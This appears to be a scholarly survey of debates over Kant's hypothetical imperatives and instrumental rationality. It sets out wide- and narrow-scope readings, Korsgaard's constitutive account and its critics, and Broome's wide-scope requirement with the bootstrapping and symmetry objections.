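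Rippon maintains, plausibly, that the division fits the wide-scope view as well. Before the swimmer decides to race, she complies with the disjunctive command automatically. Once she has decided, she must do something to avoid violating it. A writer could sensibly want different names for imperatives that people can currently violate and those they cannot. But the narrow reading better explains Kant's choice of words. "Assertoric" suggests that we can now *assert* something of the person that was previously only a possibility, and on the narrow reading we can assert that she ought to register. The footnote at 20:200, in which Kant withdraws the term "problematic", also favours the narrow reading, though not decisively.

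Happiness, the one end that Kant classes as assertoric, is a harder case for Hill. If people have this end by natural necessity, as 4:415 says, they cannot give it up, so they can comply only by taking the means. Lee mentions this in a note as a possibly significant problem for the wide-scope reading but does not pursue it. Hill's supporters might adopt Korsgaard's verdict that Kant's account of happiness is "totally confused", since Kant elsewhere makes every end a matter of free choice. That would remove the problem but require another correction to Kant.

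### From the concept of willing an end

The third objection is the most technical and probably the hardest to answer. Kant defines an analytic proposition as one whose subject contains its predicate, so Schroeder asks what the subject of the proposition at 4:417 would be on each reading.

**Narrow scope.** *Everyone who wills an end* ought to take the necessary means to it.

**Wide scope.** *Every agent* ought to be such that, if she wills an end, she takes the necessary means to it.

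To show that his proposition is analytic, Kant analyses the concept of willing an end. He says explicitly that the imperative extracts the necessary actions "merely from the concept of a volition of this end". Hill did not treat this as an obstacle when, in a 1989 article, he recast the proposition as a claim about what "any fully rational agent" wills. The recast claim has a different subject, and showing that it is analytic would require analysing the concept of an agent.

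To reach the wide-scope principle from there, one must also assume that it is analytic that people ought to do what fully rational agents do, and that whatever follows from analytic truths is itself analytic. Schroeder sees no independent reason to credit Kant with the second assumption. According to Lee, Rippon admits that the wide-scope principle is hard to read as an analysis of willing and proposes that Kant also had a looser notion of analyticity, on which a claim is analytic if denying it leads to a contradiction once all the concepts are spelled out. Lee answers that Kant may well have had that notion too, but that his wording at 4:417 shows he was not using it there.

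Lee finds a matching fault in Hill's reading of the predicate. Kant's predicate is "wills the means", but on Hill's reading it should have been "either wills the means or does not will the end". That is a weaker claim, and it would be strange for Kant to omit the second option if he had it in mind. Lee's objection seems right, since a reader who didn't know the poisoner example would never find that option in 4:417.

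### Which ends a person can will

Schroeder must still explain the case of the poisoner, and he does so through his analysis of 4:417, on which the concept of willing an end contains the idea that one ought to take the means. On this analysis, a man who ought not to take the means to murder cannot will murder, just as a married man cannot be a bachelor. The narrow conditional, that if he wills murder he ought to take the means, is true of him, but its "if" part is never true, so no command to measure out the dose follows.

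Schroeder explains how people can decide to kill each other without willing it by distinguishing two German words that English translators often render as "will". *Willkür* is the capacity for choice. Animals have it too, and their desires determine what they go after. *Wille* is the capacity to determine the laws by which one will be guided, and the Categorical Imperative limits what can come from it. A murderer chooses his end through his *Willkür*, but it could not come from his *Wille*, so he does not will it in the sense that matters for hypothetical imperatives. Philosophers who explain having an end as a kind of desire cannot give this answer, because people can desire anything, so the axe-murderer objection works against them. Schroeder claims only that Kant could have solved the problem this way if he had wanted to.

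Schroeder's account is hard to square with 4:415, where Kant says that in matters of skill the question whether the end is rational and good does not arise. For Schroeder, the answer to that question decides whether there is an imperative at all. The doctor is therefore under one and the poisoner is not, although Kant rates their precepts as equals. Schroeder could reply that Kant is comparing only the directions, and that the poisoner's directions never become a command. That is a tolerable reading of the passage, but it makes the poisoner a strange example for Kant to choose.

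Schroeder's solution also excludes a kind of poisoner whom Hill's principle covers. This poisoner is determined to kill his victim and knows that he must buy arsenic today, but he cannot bring himself to enter the shop. He is in the same condition as the swimmer. We can see that he is incoherent without approving of his end, just as we can with the woman at the fair who will not stand in line for her ride. On Hill's reading, he violates the Hypothetical Imperative until he either buys the arsenic or abandons the murder. On Schroeder's, he wills nothing in the relevant sense and has violated only the moral law.

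Jamsheed Siyar proposed a more moderate restriction in 2013, in an article on the conditionality of hypothetical imperatives. As Lee summarizes it, Siyar allows that people can will immoral ends but denies that willing such an end requires them to take the means. The requirement to take the means is not disjunctive, and it arises only from ends that a person wills permissibly. Siyar can thus agree with everybody that the poisoner wills a murder and should not carry it out. But the man who dithers outside the shop does not violate Siyar's principle either.

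Lee thinks that neither restriction is enough, because a permissible end can turn out to require an impermissible means. In Lee's example, a father wants to give his daughter her favourite toy for her birthday. Unknown to him, it has sold out, and he could get one only by stealing it, presumably from another child. The father wills a permissible end and theft is in fact the necessary means, so on a restricted narrow-scope principle he ought to will the theft. Rippon also concludes, according to the abstract of his article, that Schroeder's reply to bootstrapping cannot be complete.

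The example depends on the father's ignorance, which gives Siyar a possible reply. Kant's fuller statement at 4:417 begins "when I know" that only this action will produce the effect. If the requirement applies only to means that a person knows to be necessary, the father is not required to steal while he is ignorant. When he finds out, getting the toy in these circumstances stops being a permissible end, so he is still not required to steal. Lee objects that the proposition contains no condition about belief, but his own interpretation relies on the words "when I know".

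Korsgaard has come to a similar position. She writes that the command to take the means is conditional on consistency with morality, and that both the end and the means must at least be permissible. It is a real command whenever that condition holds. She allows that people do not have to take the means if they find them too repugnant and decide that the end is not worth it. Her view therefore includes the restriction that Siyar wants, the release that Kant describes, and a general principle that applies to everyone.

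### Lee's alternative

Lee doubts that Kant was stating a norm at 4:417, as everybody else assumes. On what he calls the "resolute" reading, the sentence simply describes what willing an end is. A person who wills an end wills *to do whatever is necessary for it*, though she may not yet know what that includes. Before the swimmer has read the entry rules, she wills to do whatever racing takes, but this does not amount to willing to register. Once she knows that registering is necessary, willing to race and willing to register become, in Kant's phrase, "one and the same thing".

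On Lee's reading, the awkward proviso about reason's decisive influence concerns knowledge. Lee cites a line from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:59), where Kant gives reason the task of appraising the relation of means to ends. Once reason has made that appraisal, a person who does not will the means does not will the end either.

This is an attractive account of 4:417. It keeps willing an end as Kant's subject and willing the means as his predicate, and it adds no principle that would compete with the moral law at 4:419 or 4:421. The poisoner's precept is only a statement of what is needed to kill reliably. "Ought" in such sentences expresses the same kind of necessity as "you have to grind corn to make flour", which nobody takes to be a command of reason. Kant says at 5:26 that rules of skill are "only theoretical principles", and his example is how someone who would like to eat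 bread must construct a mill. Kong (2012), in *The normative source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, had already argued that hypothetical imperatives draw on standards of theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency instead of on laws that reason gives to itself.

But on Lee's reading, nobody can be in the swimmer's condition. She knows that she must register and will not do it, so she does not will to race, even if she tells her friends she does. It would make no sense to ask whether reason commands her to register or lets her give up the race, because she has already given it up.

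Lee accepts this and tries to make it plausible. He imagines someone who says "I shall build muscle", admits that this takes regular exercise, announces that he shan't do any, and then insists that he *shall* build muscle. This is puzzling, but it would not be if he had said "I want to", because wanting does not commit a person to anything. The example is good but extreme, since few people announce both halves together. The ordinary case is more like that of the swimmer, who has packed her bag and told the club she is coming, but keeps closing the registration page out of fear or laziness. Saying that she has stopped willing the race seems to decide the case in the theory's favour.

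The reading is also hard to reconcile with 4:414, where Kant explains why some wills need imperatives by listing two failures, ignorance of the good and acting on a maxim opposed to reason. The first fits Lee's account. Lee takes the second to be only immorality because, he argues, hypothetical imperatives are not laws and so cannot be the objective principles that such a maxim opposes. Yet Kant appears to be describing both hypothetical and categorical imperatives in that passage, and if Lee is right, half of the description applies only to categorical ones.

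Karimi's *The Possibility of Technical Imperative in Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (2025) takes up two challenges. The first is the common observation that people often will an end without willing the appropriate means. The second is that many practical inferences look valid, and their validity seems to require technical imperatives as a premise. Hill wanted a general principle for this second reason. Someone who reasons "I am going to race, racing requires registering, so I ought to register" appears to rely on something that connects ends with oughts, which a description of willing does not obviously supply.

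### Prudential failure and Kant's later revisions

Yamamoto (2025), in *Toward a Kantian theory of prudential irrationality*, sorts recent positions by whether they allow for people who fail in prudence without failing in morality. Jens Timmermann denied in 2022 that the hypothetical imperative has normative force, which Yamamoto takes to rule out instrumental irrationality altogether. He counts Korsgaard among those who allow for it, but she makes the hypothetical imperative subordinate to the categorical one, and so risks either turning every imprudence into a moral matter or loosening the tie between freedom and the moral law. Yamamoto concludes that neither model preserves the main elements of Kant's philosophy while leaving room for a theory of instrumental irrationality.

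Yamamoto also argues that mistaken beliefs are not enough to make an action irrational. This is a problem for Lee, who traces imprudence to ignorance. Kant defines a passion as an inclination that stops reason from comparing it with the sum of a person's inclinations (7:266), and Lee can plausibly describe a man with such a passion as not seeing what would make him happy. But if Yamamoto is right, this man is mistaken rather than irrational, and the negative model is correct.

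The dates of Kant's texts may explain part of the disagreement. Yamamoto says that Kant presents both kinds of imperative as normative in the *Groundwork*, and that revisions in the later *Critiques* change this. Lee's clearest support, the line about the mill and the remark that precepts of skill belong to our theoretical knowledge of nature, comes from those later works. Lee offers it as evidence that Kant's view was continuous. But Kant presents the footnote at 20:200 as the correction of a mistake, so the theoretical view of 1788 and 1790 may be a reason to think he held a different one in 1785.

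## Korsgaard on why willing an end commits one to the means, and her critics since 1997

Kant's interpreters dispute whether he thought reason commands anyone to take the means to an end. David Hume's account of reason had ruled out such a command some 45 years before the *Groundwork*. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume holds that reason discovers truth and falsehood. Passions, volitions and actions, unlike beliefs, cannot be true or false, so he concludes that they cannot be "either contrary or conformable to reason".

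If Hume is right, reason can correct someone's pursuit of an end only by correcting a false belief. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, describes a person who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, mistaking it for vodka. The drink will be horrible, but mixing it makes sense given what she believes, and she will stop when someone tells her what is in the glass. In *Against All Reason?* (2009), a defence of Hume, Finlay knows of no passage where Hume explicitly says that a person can knowingly neglect the means without offending reason, but he thinks this plainly follows from what Hume does say.

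In 1997, Broome gave the counterexample of a man who sits singing in a burning hotel. The man intends to get out alive and knows that he has to leave his room to do so. He has no false belief, yet something has surely gone wrong with his reasoning.

A follower of Hume can answer that the man does not really want to live, or that he does not understand what the fire will do. Korsgaard objects that people who always give one of these answers have turned a principle of reason into a prediction. On their view, "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" means only that you would be motivated to go if you understood what your happiness depends on. It is the same "ought" as in "he ought to be home by now", said of someone who left the office an hour ago. Korsgaard says that even if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticized, we would not conclude that reason requires them to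 do so.

### From wanting an end to willing it

Korsgaard gave her own answer in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and developed it over the next few years. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that neither main tradition can explain why we have to take the means to our ends. In her view, empiricists such as Hume cannot explain how this requirement guides anyone, and rationalists cannot explain how it motivates anyone.

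Korsgaard's argument starts from Kant's condition that a principle can guide only someone who is able to violate it. Desire cannot supply an "ought" that a person could violate. Wanting an end may make a person want the means, but that is just one desire causing another, which can happen whether or not the person has decided on anything.

According to Korsgaard, willing is different because a person who wills an end sets herself to be its cause, as in Kant's account. *The normative source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* quotes her description of this as an inward act of "prescribing the end along with the means it requires to yourself". On this view, a swimmer who wills to race has already told herself to do what racing takes, and she applies that instruction when she learns that she has to fill in a registration form. Korsgaard hopes to explain both the instruction's authority over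 the swimmer and its power to move her by the fact that she gives it to herself.

In a passage that Finlay quotes from the 1996 book, Korsgaard then imagines never following such instructions and always letting herself "be derailed by difficulty or dread or dullness". Her desire for the end and the desires that draw her away from it would each prevail in turn, and she would never really will anything. Nothing would distinguish her will from her impulses. She concludes, "I, considered as an agent, do not exist."

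Philosophers call this a constitutive account because it makes following the principle part of what willing is. People can still violate the principle, which Korsgaard compares to the rules of English grammar. Those rules describe what people do insofar as they are speaking English, and they also set a standard that a particular sentence can fail to meet. In a note to her recent article on Kant, Korsgaard says that attempts at volition can likewise fall short of its standards. So the swimmer who keeps closing the registration page is trying to will the race and doing it badly.

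Korsgaard also thinks that to stay committed to an end despite distraction and weakness, I need something to say to myself in its favour, so in willing an end I must treat it as something I have reason to pursue. She concludes that nobody is required to take the means to her ends unless there are also ends she is required to have. *The normative source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* tests this on G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has made it his end to kill someone. On the paper's reading of Korsgaard, he would have to will his policy of killing as a universal law, and so would have to abandon it. The paper objects that this confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of morality, and it is hard to see what mistake the Mafioso has made as a planner.

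### Changing one's mind or being derailed

Korsgaard lets people give up an end when the means repel them, so she needs to distinguish deciding to drop an end from merely failing to pursue it, though the two can look the same to an observer. In one of her examples, a woman wills to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the moment comes. She might say afterwards that she decided the ride was not worth it. If that is true, she gave up the end, as Korsgaard allows, but if it is false, her will failed.

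Korsgaard's account of rationalization in the 1999 lecture suggests a test. In her view, when an addict tells himself that taking the drug is all right just this once, his will has failed and he makes up the judgement to hide the failure from himself, so the judgement is not what leads him to take the drug. People acting on a post-hypnotic suggestion similarly invent a reason when asked for one. By this test, the woman gave up her end only if her decision explains why she walked away. If she made up the decision on the way to the car park, she walked away because of terror.

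This distinction seems right, although the woman may not know which side of it she is on. Fear can be involved on either side, since two minutes of terror may be a good reason to skip a ride, but the same terror may also drive her out of the queue before she has weighed anything.

People can also lose an end without deciding to. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a past resolution binds us as long as we have not consciously retracted it. Finlay imagines that as a child he resolved never to force his future children to eat vegetables, and that he has never consciously retracted the resolution. It would still be absurd to call him irrational for insisting that his daughter eat hers.

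The argument about being derailed has a further problem. A man might drop every end as soon as it becomes difficult, sincerely and by decision. He never intends an end while refusing the means, so he is never means-end incoherent. Korsgaard might say that he has no will of his own, and she might be right, but his fault is fickleness. The swimmer, by contrast, may be steady in everything else and still be incoherent this evening. The argument seems to bear more on how often people may change their ends than on why they must take the means while they keep them.

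### Ends the agent does not think good

Wallace rejects the link Korsgaard makes between willing an end and endorsing it. He writes that, in a spiteful mood, he might resolve to burn all his roommate's books without believing this was good or justified in any way. Korsgaard holds that a choice must involve a general law, since otherwise nothing would count as failing to carry it out, and the choice would be no different from an event in the agent's body. Wallace agrees that failure must be possible but thinks a plan is enough to make it possible. If he forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen, he has failed to do what he resolved to do, whether or not he thinks burning the books is good.

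Korsgaard considers a "heroic existentialist", who sees nothing independently good about his end but believes that his own choice has given him a reason to pursue it. She doubts that anyone could hold on to an end if all he could say for it was that he wanted it yesterday. Wallace replies that the book-burner can also say that he has resolved to burn the books. This does not justify burning them, but people can carry out intentions that they cannot justify to themselves. Wallace also gives the example of someone who decides, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum, and keeps trying after finding the first shop closed and the second sold out.

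Wallace thinks Korsgaard is right about long-term plans. If he believed he ought to spend next Saturday at the office reading admissions files, it would be peculiar for him to say he intends to stay home and watch the game. He would be hoping not to act on that intention, and nobody can plan around an intention like that. He also admits in a note that he would almost certainly stop burning the books if a football game on television caught his interest, because his anger would have faded by then. Ends that people do not endorse are probably easier to give up than most.

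But the rum buyer is under the usual requirement for as long as he has his end. If he intended to get the rum tonight and knew that only one shop in town was still open, but did not intend to go there, he would be incoherent in the same way as the swimmer. This is a strong reason to reject the claim that the requirement applies only to ends the agent endorses, and without that claim Korsgaard loses her argument from instrumental reason to required ends. Wallace keeps the other half of her account. He agrees that a person has to take the means because she is committed to bringing the end about and does not merely want it, but he thinks the requirement gets its force from the coherence of her beliefs.

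### One lapse and the loss of agency

Korsgaard warns that someone who *always* gives way ceases to be an agent. Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver have replied that one lapse does not destroy agency. Finlay compares the principle to the advice to brush one's teeth, since never brushing is a mistake but one can skip a night. If the swimmer's only concern is to keep a will of her own, she can ignore the registration page this evening and on many others.

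Finlay also asks why anyone should mind losing a self of this kind, when Buddhism and existentialism both teach people to see it as an illusion. Korsgaard could reply that people want to exist as agents, but then the requirement to take the means depends on a desire after all. Or she could reply that people are rationally required to go on existing as agents, but that requirement is less obvious than the one it is supposed to support.

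Korsgaard seems to think that agents do not need a reason to go on being agents. "We do have to act," she writes in the recent article, and on her view acting brings its own standards. This gives her a better reply about lapses than the threat of non-existence does. A person who utters one ungrammatical sentence has broken a rule of English but is still speaking it. Similarly, the swimmer can remain an agent even though her willing is defective this evening. This reply does not explain why the swimmer should care about a single defect, especially if registering would be unpleasant and the race is not worth much.

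### Whether anyone can refuse the means and keep the end

Finlay thinks the defect Korsgaard describes never occurs. He says a command of reason must meet two conditions: people must be able to violate it, and it must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. A flat command to take the means fails the second condition, because it would require people to take even immoral means. Finlay therefore settles on a disjunctive principle like Hill's, stated in terms of intentions. He finds it entirely reasonable but argues that nobody can violate it.

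He says that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and therefore to intend the necessary means, whatever they are. It does not immediately follow that a person intends the particular action she believes necessary. Suppose Finlay wants to spot a kitten on a dark floor so that he does not step on it, and believes that he must turn on the light. He also believes that this will startle the fish, but he does not intend to startle the fish. He can therefore intend an action under one description without intending it under another.

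Finlay closes this gap by comparing an intention to automatic targeting. A person who intends something is disposed to keep track of it as she deliberates and as circumstances change. Her belief about the means picks out the feature of the action that will bring about the end. As long as Finlay believes that he has to turn on the light to see the kitten, he will keep track of the light and ignore the fish as he tries to see it. He thinks that intending to turn on the light is nothing more than this.

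Finlay then reinterprets the standard examples. A smoker who has resolved to quit can have another cigarette without contradicting his end, since he could still quit tomorrow. But if he has resolved never to smoke again after a certain moment, Finlay cannot imagine him smoking after that moment while still intending not to. The smoker must have abandoned the intention or deceived himself, perhaps by thinking that the moment has not yet arrived in the Pacific time zone. Likewise, the woman who turns away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it.

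On this view, as on Lee's reading of Kant, anyone who knowingly refuses the means has already given up the end. This removes Korsgaard's difficulty about telling a change of mind from a failure of will. But it also removes the requirement to take the means or give up the end, since everybody satisfies it at every moment.

Finlay suggests that we call such people irrational because we are siding with their stable desires against their fleeting ones. A football player who fouls someone in a fit of rage, and so loses his team the victory he has long wanted, has acted against the desires that usually guide him. This account is plausible for the footballer and the smoker, but it fits the man in the burning hotel less well, since we don't have to suppose that he feels a sudden passion for singing.

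Korsgaard allows for violations by dividing the agent in two. One part wills the end while the other, made up of impulses and desires, can resist, so the woman may still will the ride even when her terror makes her leave. Finlay answers that people act voluntarily when they act on a desire, unlike when they blink, so the desire cannot be outside the will. Joseph Raz thinks that a person who neglects the means no longer has the end only if she feels no conflict, guilt or remorse. Finlay replies that people can have such feelings about ends they merely desire, or think they ought to have willed.

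He is right that feelings are weak evidence. What the swimmer does once the obstacle is gone may be more revealing. Suppose a clubmate fills in the form for her, and the next morning she gets up and drives to the pool without having to decide anything. It is natural to say she intended to race all along. Finlay could say that she gave up the end each time she closed the page and later took it up again, since he accepts that people can abandon an end temporarily. But he describes intentions as dispositions, and dispositions do not always take effect. The swimmer's disposition to keep track of the means might be strong enough to count as an intention to race and still fail, on one bad evening, to make her intend to register.

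Finlay concedes that people sometimes neglect the means because they are not thinking about their intention, though he is inclined to treat this as a failure of memory. He is probably right about the woman at the roller coaster and about many smokers, but his argument does not show that nobody is ever in the swimmer's condition.

### Why the principle cannot be one more end

Some followers of Hume explain the requirement by a universal desire to take the means to one's ends, which might be a product of evolution. Finlay mentions the objection that such a desire could only be contingent, so somebody might lack it. In 1997, Peter Railton and James Dreier developed a different objection, modelled on an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. In the dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles persuades him to accept a third premise, that if the first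 two are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises for ever without success, because the tortoise lacks the readiness to infer anything from them.

The swimmer could be like the tortoise. She intends to race and knows that she must register, but this does not move her to do it. Suppose she now acquires the further end of taking the means to her ends. Registering is a means to this end too, but knowing the means to an end did not move her before, so the new end makes no difference. A third end, of taking the means to the second, would not help either. So what leads people from their ends to the means cannot be just another end.

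Korsgaard makes a related point about belief. A person could believe P, believe that if P then Q, and believe Q without noticing any connection between them. To reason, she has to put the premises together herself. Korsgaard admits that this threatens her own view with a regress, because if reasoning is something we do, it might depend on some deeper rational activity. She hopes to stop the regress by deriving the principle from what it is to determine oneself to act, so that following it is not a separate act from willing the end.

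If the regress argument works, taking the means to her ends cannot be just another aim that the swimmer could give up, as she could give up racing. But this does not show that reason commands her to take the means. Finlay can accept the whole argument because, on his account, nobody needs this additional aim. He holds that anyone who intends to race and knows that racing requires registering already intends to register.

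## Broome's wide-scope requirement and the symmetry objection, since 1999

If people can keep an end while refusing the means, as Korsgaard believes and Finlay denies, they should be breaking some rule. Broome argued in 1999 that the rule forbids this combination but does not command taking the means. Hill's disjunctive principle already had roughly this form, but Hill was interpreting Kant. Broome wanted a requirement that holds whatever Kant thought, and he kept it separate from claims about what people have reason to do. His opponents, chiefly Schroeder and Kolodny, think his rule is too symmetrical between the three ways of satisfying it.

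### The ruler and his rival

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. So far he does not intend to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how the narrow-scope formula leads to bootstrapping:

1. If the ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, then rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
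2. He has this intention and this belief.
3. So rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
4. People ought to do whatever rationality requires of them.
5. So he ought to intend to kill his rival.

Line 1 is the narrow formula, and lines 3 and 5 follow by ordinary logic. No premise concerns the rival's crimes or the good of the country, so the ruler's ambition, together with a belief about what it will take, is enough to make it true that he ought to plan a murder. A similar problem would arise for beliefs. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip report, Broome pointed out that every proposition entails itself, so if believing something made it reasonable to believe whatever follows from it, any belief could make itself reasonable.

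The wide formula puts the whole conditional in line 1 under "requires", so line 3 no longer follows. Deriving it would require a further principle, factual detachment, by which if *p* is true, and rationality requires that if *p* then *q*, then rationality requires that *q*. Most philosophers reject that principle. The ruler's case suggests why, since *p* includes his own intention to stay in power, and it would be odd to treat that intention as fixed while working out what coherence demands of him. Even with line 4 added, the wide formula implies only that he ought to give up the intention, give up the belief or intend the murder. He can comply by deciding to retire, at least if he is able to give up power as an end.

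Kolodny also avoids line 5, but by rejecting line 4, since he takes bootstrapping to show that requirements of coherence do not settle what anyone ought to do. Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, thinks the narrow formula has a problem even if line 4 is rejected. Suppose someone intends to do something obviously crazy. The formula implies that rationality requires him to intend the means, but that intention would be crazy too. If he sees this and gives up the project, it is implausible that he has thereby failed to do something rationality required.

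Shpall (2011), in *Wide and narrow scope*, gives a similar example of a man who believes, on hopeless evidence, that he ought to spit on Velázquez's *Las Meninas*. Any sensible adviser would tell him to give up the belief. Shpall uses "required" to mean what a person rationally should do, all things considered, and in that sense the narrow formula has absurd results. But a defender of the formula could say that it covers only what follows from these particular attitudes, and that the man must give them up under other requirements.

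Some critics say the wide-scope view misreads ordinary English. When people say "if you want to stay in power, you ought to watch your generals", they do not seem to be offering a choice between watching the generals and giving up power, and many philosophers of language deny that such sentences have a wide-scope meaning. Kiesewetter and Worsnip answer that the view does not depend on what these sentences mean, because one can state the requirement without an "if", as a ban on a combination of attitudes.

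### Eight combinations and one violation

The ruler may have or lack the end, the belief and the intention to kill, which makes eight combinations.

| | Intends to stay in power | Believes he must intend to kill | Intends to kill | Wide-scope requirement | Narrow-scope requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | satisfied | in force and satisfied |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | violated | in force and violated |
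| 3 | yes | no | yes | satisfied | not in force |
| 4 | yes | no | no | satisfied | not in force |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | satisfied | not in force |
| 6 | no | yes | no | satisfied | not in force |
| 7 | no | no | yes | satisfied | not in force |
| 8 | no | no | no | satisfied | not in force |

Only row 2 violates the wide-scope requirement. In row 1 the "then" part of the conditional is true, and in rows 3 to 8 the "if" part is false.

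Satisfying the requirement therefore takes little. The ruler in row 1 satisfies it while plotting a murder. In row 5 he has accepted losing power but still intends to kill his rival, perhaps out of spite. Row 8 would also describe a gardener who has never thought about holding power. None of them is means-end incoherent, and the requirement does not cover their other faults.

A ruler in row 2 can come to satisfy the requirement through a single change. He can form the intention to kill (row 1), lose the belief (row 4) or give up the end (row 6). The other four rows that comply require more than one change. To reach row 8, for example, he would have to give up the end and lose the belief.

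The last column shows that the narrow formula is violated in the same row and no other. On this view too, the ruler may give up his ambition for power. If he does, the requirement stops applying to him rather than being satisfied, just as New York's traffic law stops applying to a driver who leaves the state.

Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, concludes that the debate over scope is "sterile" if the requirements concern only which states a person may be in. The difference between the two formulas then matters only as much as the difference between satisfying a requirement and not violating it. This is nearly right, except that while the ruler is still in row 2, the narrow formula requires him to intend the murder and the wide one requires him to get out of row 2.

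The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another consideration in favour of the wide formula, the thought that anyone who escapes incoherence thereby satisfies some requirement, whether he takes the means or gives up the end. The wide formula explains this easily. But it is hard to be sure that we think an abdicating ruler has met a demand, and not simply that he is no longer incoherent.

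Broome also noticed that narrow-scope requirements can conflict. Suppose the ruler also intends to keep the support of the bishops, and believes he will do so only if he intends to spare his rival. Under the narrow formula, rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival and also to intend to spare him, though it is surely irrational to intend both. Under the wide formula, he can satisfy both requirements by dropping one of his ends and taking the means to the other. Kolodny thinks that, as long as the requirements concern states, such conflicts only confirm that the choice between formulas matters little. He accepts that one can use them to argue against narrow requirements on how people *revise* their attitudes, and suggests a reply.

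Part of the trouble may lie in the word "requires". Broome (2007), in *Requirements*, separates two meanings of phrases such as "rationality requires". Rationality can be a property of a person, in which case it requires whatever someone must be like to have that property. The narrow formula then looks hopeless, since the ruler could be perfectly rational without intending the murder, by not intending to stay in power. Rationality can also be a source of requirements, as the law is, and the formula then has a better chance. A law can require dog owners to buy a licence and require nothing of other people, so someone who gives his dog away is no longer under the requirement, though he has not met it.

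### Why the requirement is strict

Broome calls the requirement strict because, unlike a reason, it cannot be outweighed. In an example of Shpall's, the fact that flowers would brighten the day of the geology department's secretary is a reason to take her some, but it is perfectly all right not to, since one has reason to do countless other things. A man in row 2, who intends an end but refuses what he believes to be the means, cannot excuse himself by saying that he had some reason to be coherent but more reason not to be.

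This is an argument against explaining the ruler's fault by a reason. Suppose his intention to stay in power gave him a reason to intend the murder. The reasons against murder would presumably outweigh it, so he would be right not to intend the murder, and there would be nothing to criticize in row 2. But he is still incoherent while he intends to stay in power. The explanation therefore gives him a reason he should not have and does not explain his fault. Appealing to a reason to be coherent does not help, because that reason might also be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this proposal cannot explain why people in his condition *always* violate a requirement.

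On the wide formula, a strict requirement forbids only a combination of attitudes. The ruler may never intend the end without intending the means (row 2), but the formula does not demand any single attitude of him. A reason, by contrast, can favour a particular action but be outweighed by other reasons. Broome needs both strictness and wide scope, because a strict requirement with narrow scope would require the ruler to intend the murder.

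### Three unequal exits

Suppose the ruler is too squeamish to plan a murder and so persuades himself that his rival is harmless, though his spies have told him nothing of the kind. He has moved from row 2 to row 4, so he now satisfies the wide-scope requirement as fully as if he had faced the facts and given up power. Schroeder objects that a principle of rationality should not treat these two responses as equally good. In his own example, a person who believes she ought to do something can follow her conscience by bringing her intentions into line with the belief, or she can rationalize by dropping the belief "because you are not going to do it, anyway". Schroeder says that on the wide-scope view, rationalizing is as good a way to comply as following one's conscience.

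Objectors also find fault with dropping the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, this can seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it, and less rational than taking the means. Brunero gives the example of someone who intends to pass a test and believes that passing requires studying, but does not intend to study. Forming the intention to study seems the most rational response, giving up on the test less rational, and giving up the belief that studying is necessary the least rational.

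This ranking is plausible for the student but not for the ruler, who does far better to give up his end than to take the means. So the objection cannot be that taking the means is always best. Way thinks the objection has to concern the grounds on which people change their attitudes, since the wide-scope view can allow that someone in a particular situation is required to have a particular intention.

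The narrow formula does not rule out the squeamish ruler's self-deception either, because it no longer applies to him once he has talked himself out of the belief. It does have some advantage, since his self-deception does not count as complying with it. But whichever formula we choose, we need another principle to explain what is wrong with wishful thinking.

### Coherent attitudes and the grounds for them

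Way supplies this further principle by distinguishing an attitude that it is rational to have from an attitude that someone is rational in having. For example, the evidence may support a belief that a person holds because of an obvious fallacy. So a theory of rationality needs "basing principles", about when one attitude is a proper ground for forming or dropping another, as well as principles that forbid certain combinations of attitudes. The squeamish ruler satisfies the requirement of means-end coherence but violates a basing principle.

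Way sketches two accounts of proper grounds without committing himself to either. On the first, reasoning must never lead from correct attitudes to incorrect ones, just as valid arguments never lead from truths to falsehoods. On the second, a belief is a proper ground for dropping an attitude only if what one believes would, if true, be a reason against that attitude. Way applies both accounts to conscience, but they also apply to the ruler. He may be right both that he will never plan a murder and that nothing else will keep him in power, so dropping the second belief because of the first can mean losing a true belief. His squeamishness is also not evidence that his rival is harmless.

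The two accounts imply less criticism of people who give up their ends. If the swimmer is not going to register, and nobody can race without registering, then she is not going to race, and that seems a fairly good reason to stop intending to. Way calls it typically unreasonable to give up an end because one is not going to take the means, but he may be conceding too much. The problem seems to be treating one's own reluctance as something to predict and plan around when one could fill in the form.

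Schroeder anticipated a reply of this sort and argued that it would bring the narrow formula back. If another principle forbids the ruler to give up his belief, and another forbids him to give up his end, he can comply with every requirement only by intending the murder. Way answers that basing principles forbid giving up an attitude only *on bad grounds*. The ruler can drop the end because it does not justify murder, or drop the belief because a spy brings news, without violating any of the principles.

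Way thinks basing principles are not enough on their own, because someone can be in row 2 without holding any attitude on a bad ground. Perhaps the ruler has excellent grounds for his belief about the rival, and would have had excellent grounds for wanting to govern if governing had required less of him. His fault is the missing intention, and only a principle about combinations of attitudes identifies that as a fault. For Way, anyone who violates a wide-scope requirement is irrational, but someone who complies with one is not necessarily rational. This seems a sufficient answer to Schroeder's example. It gives up the claim that the formula is a complete account of instrumental rationality, but the wide-scope view does not need that claim.

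### States and processes

In his 2005 article, Kolodny imagines a bolt of lightning removing one of two inconsistent beliefs he holds. He goes from an irrational state to a rational one, but not by a rational process. He therefore distinguishes state requirements, which prohibit being in certain states, from process requirements, which govern how to form, keep or revise attitudes so as to avoid or leave those states. A state requirement does not specify anything to *do*, so Kolodny thinks that only process requirements can guide people.

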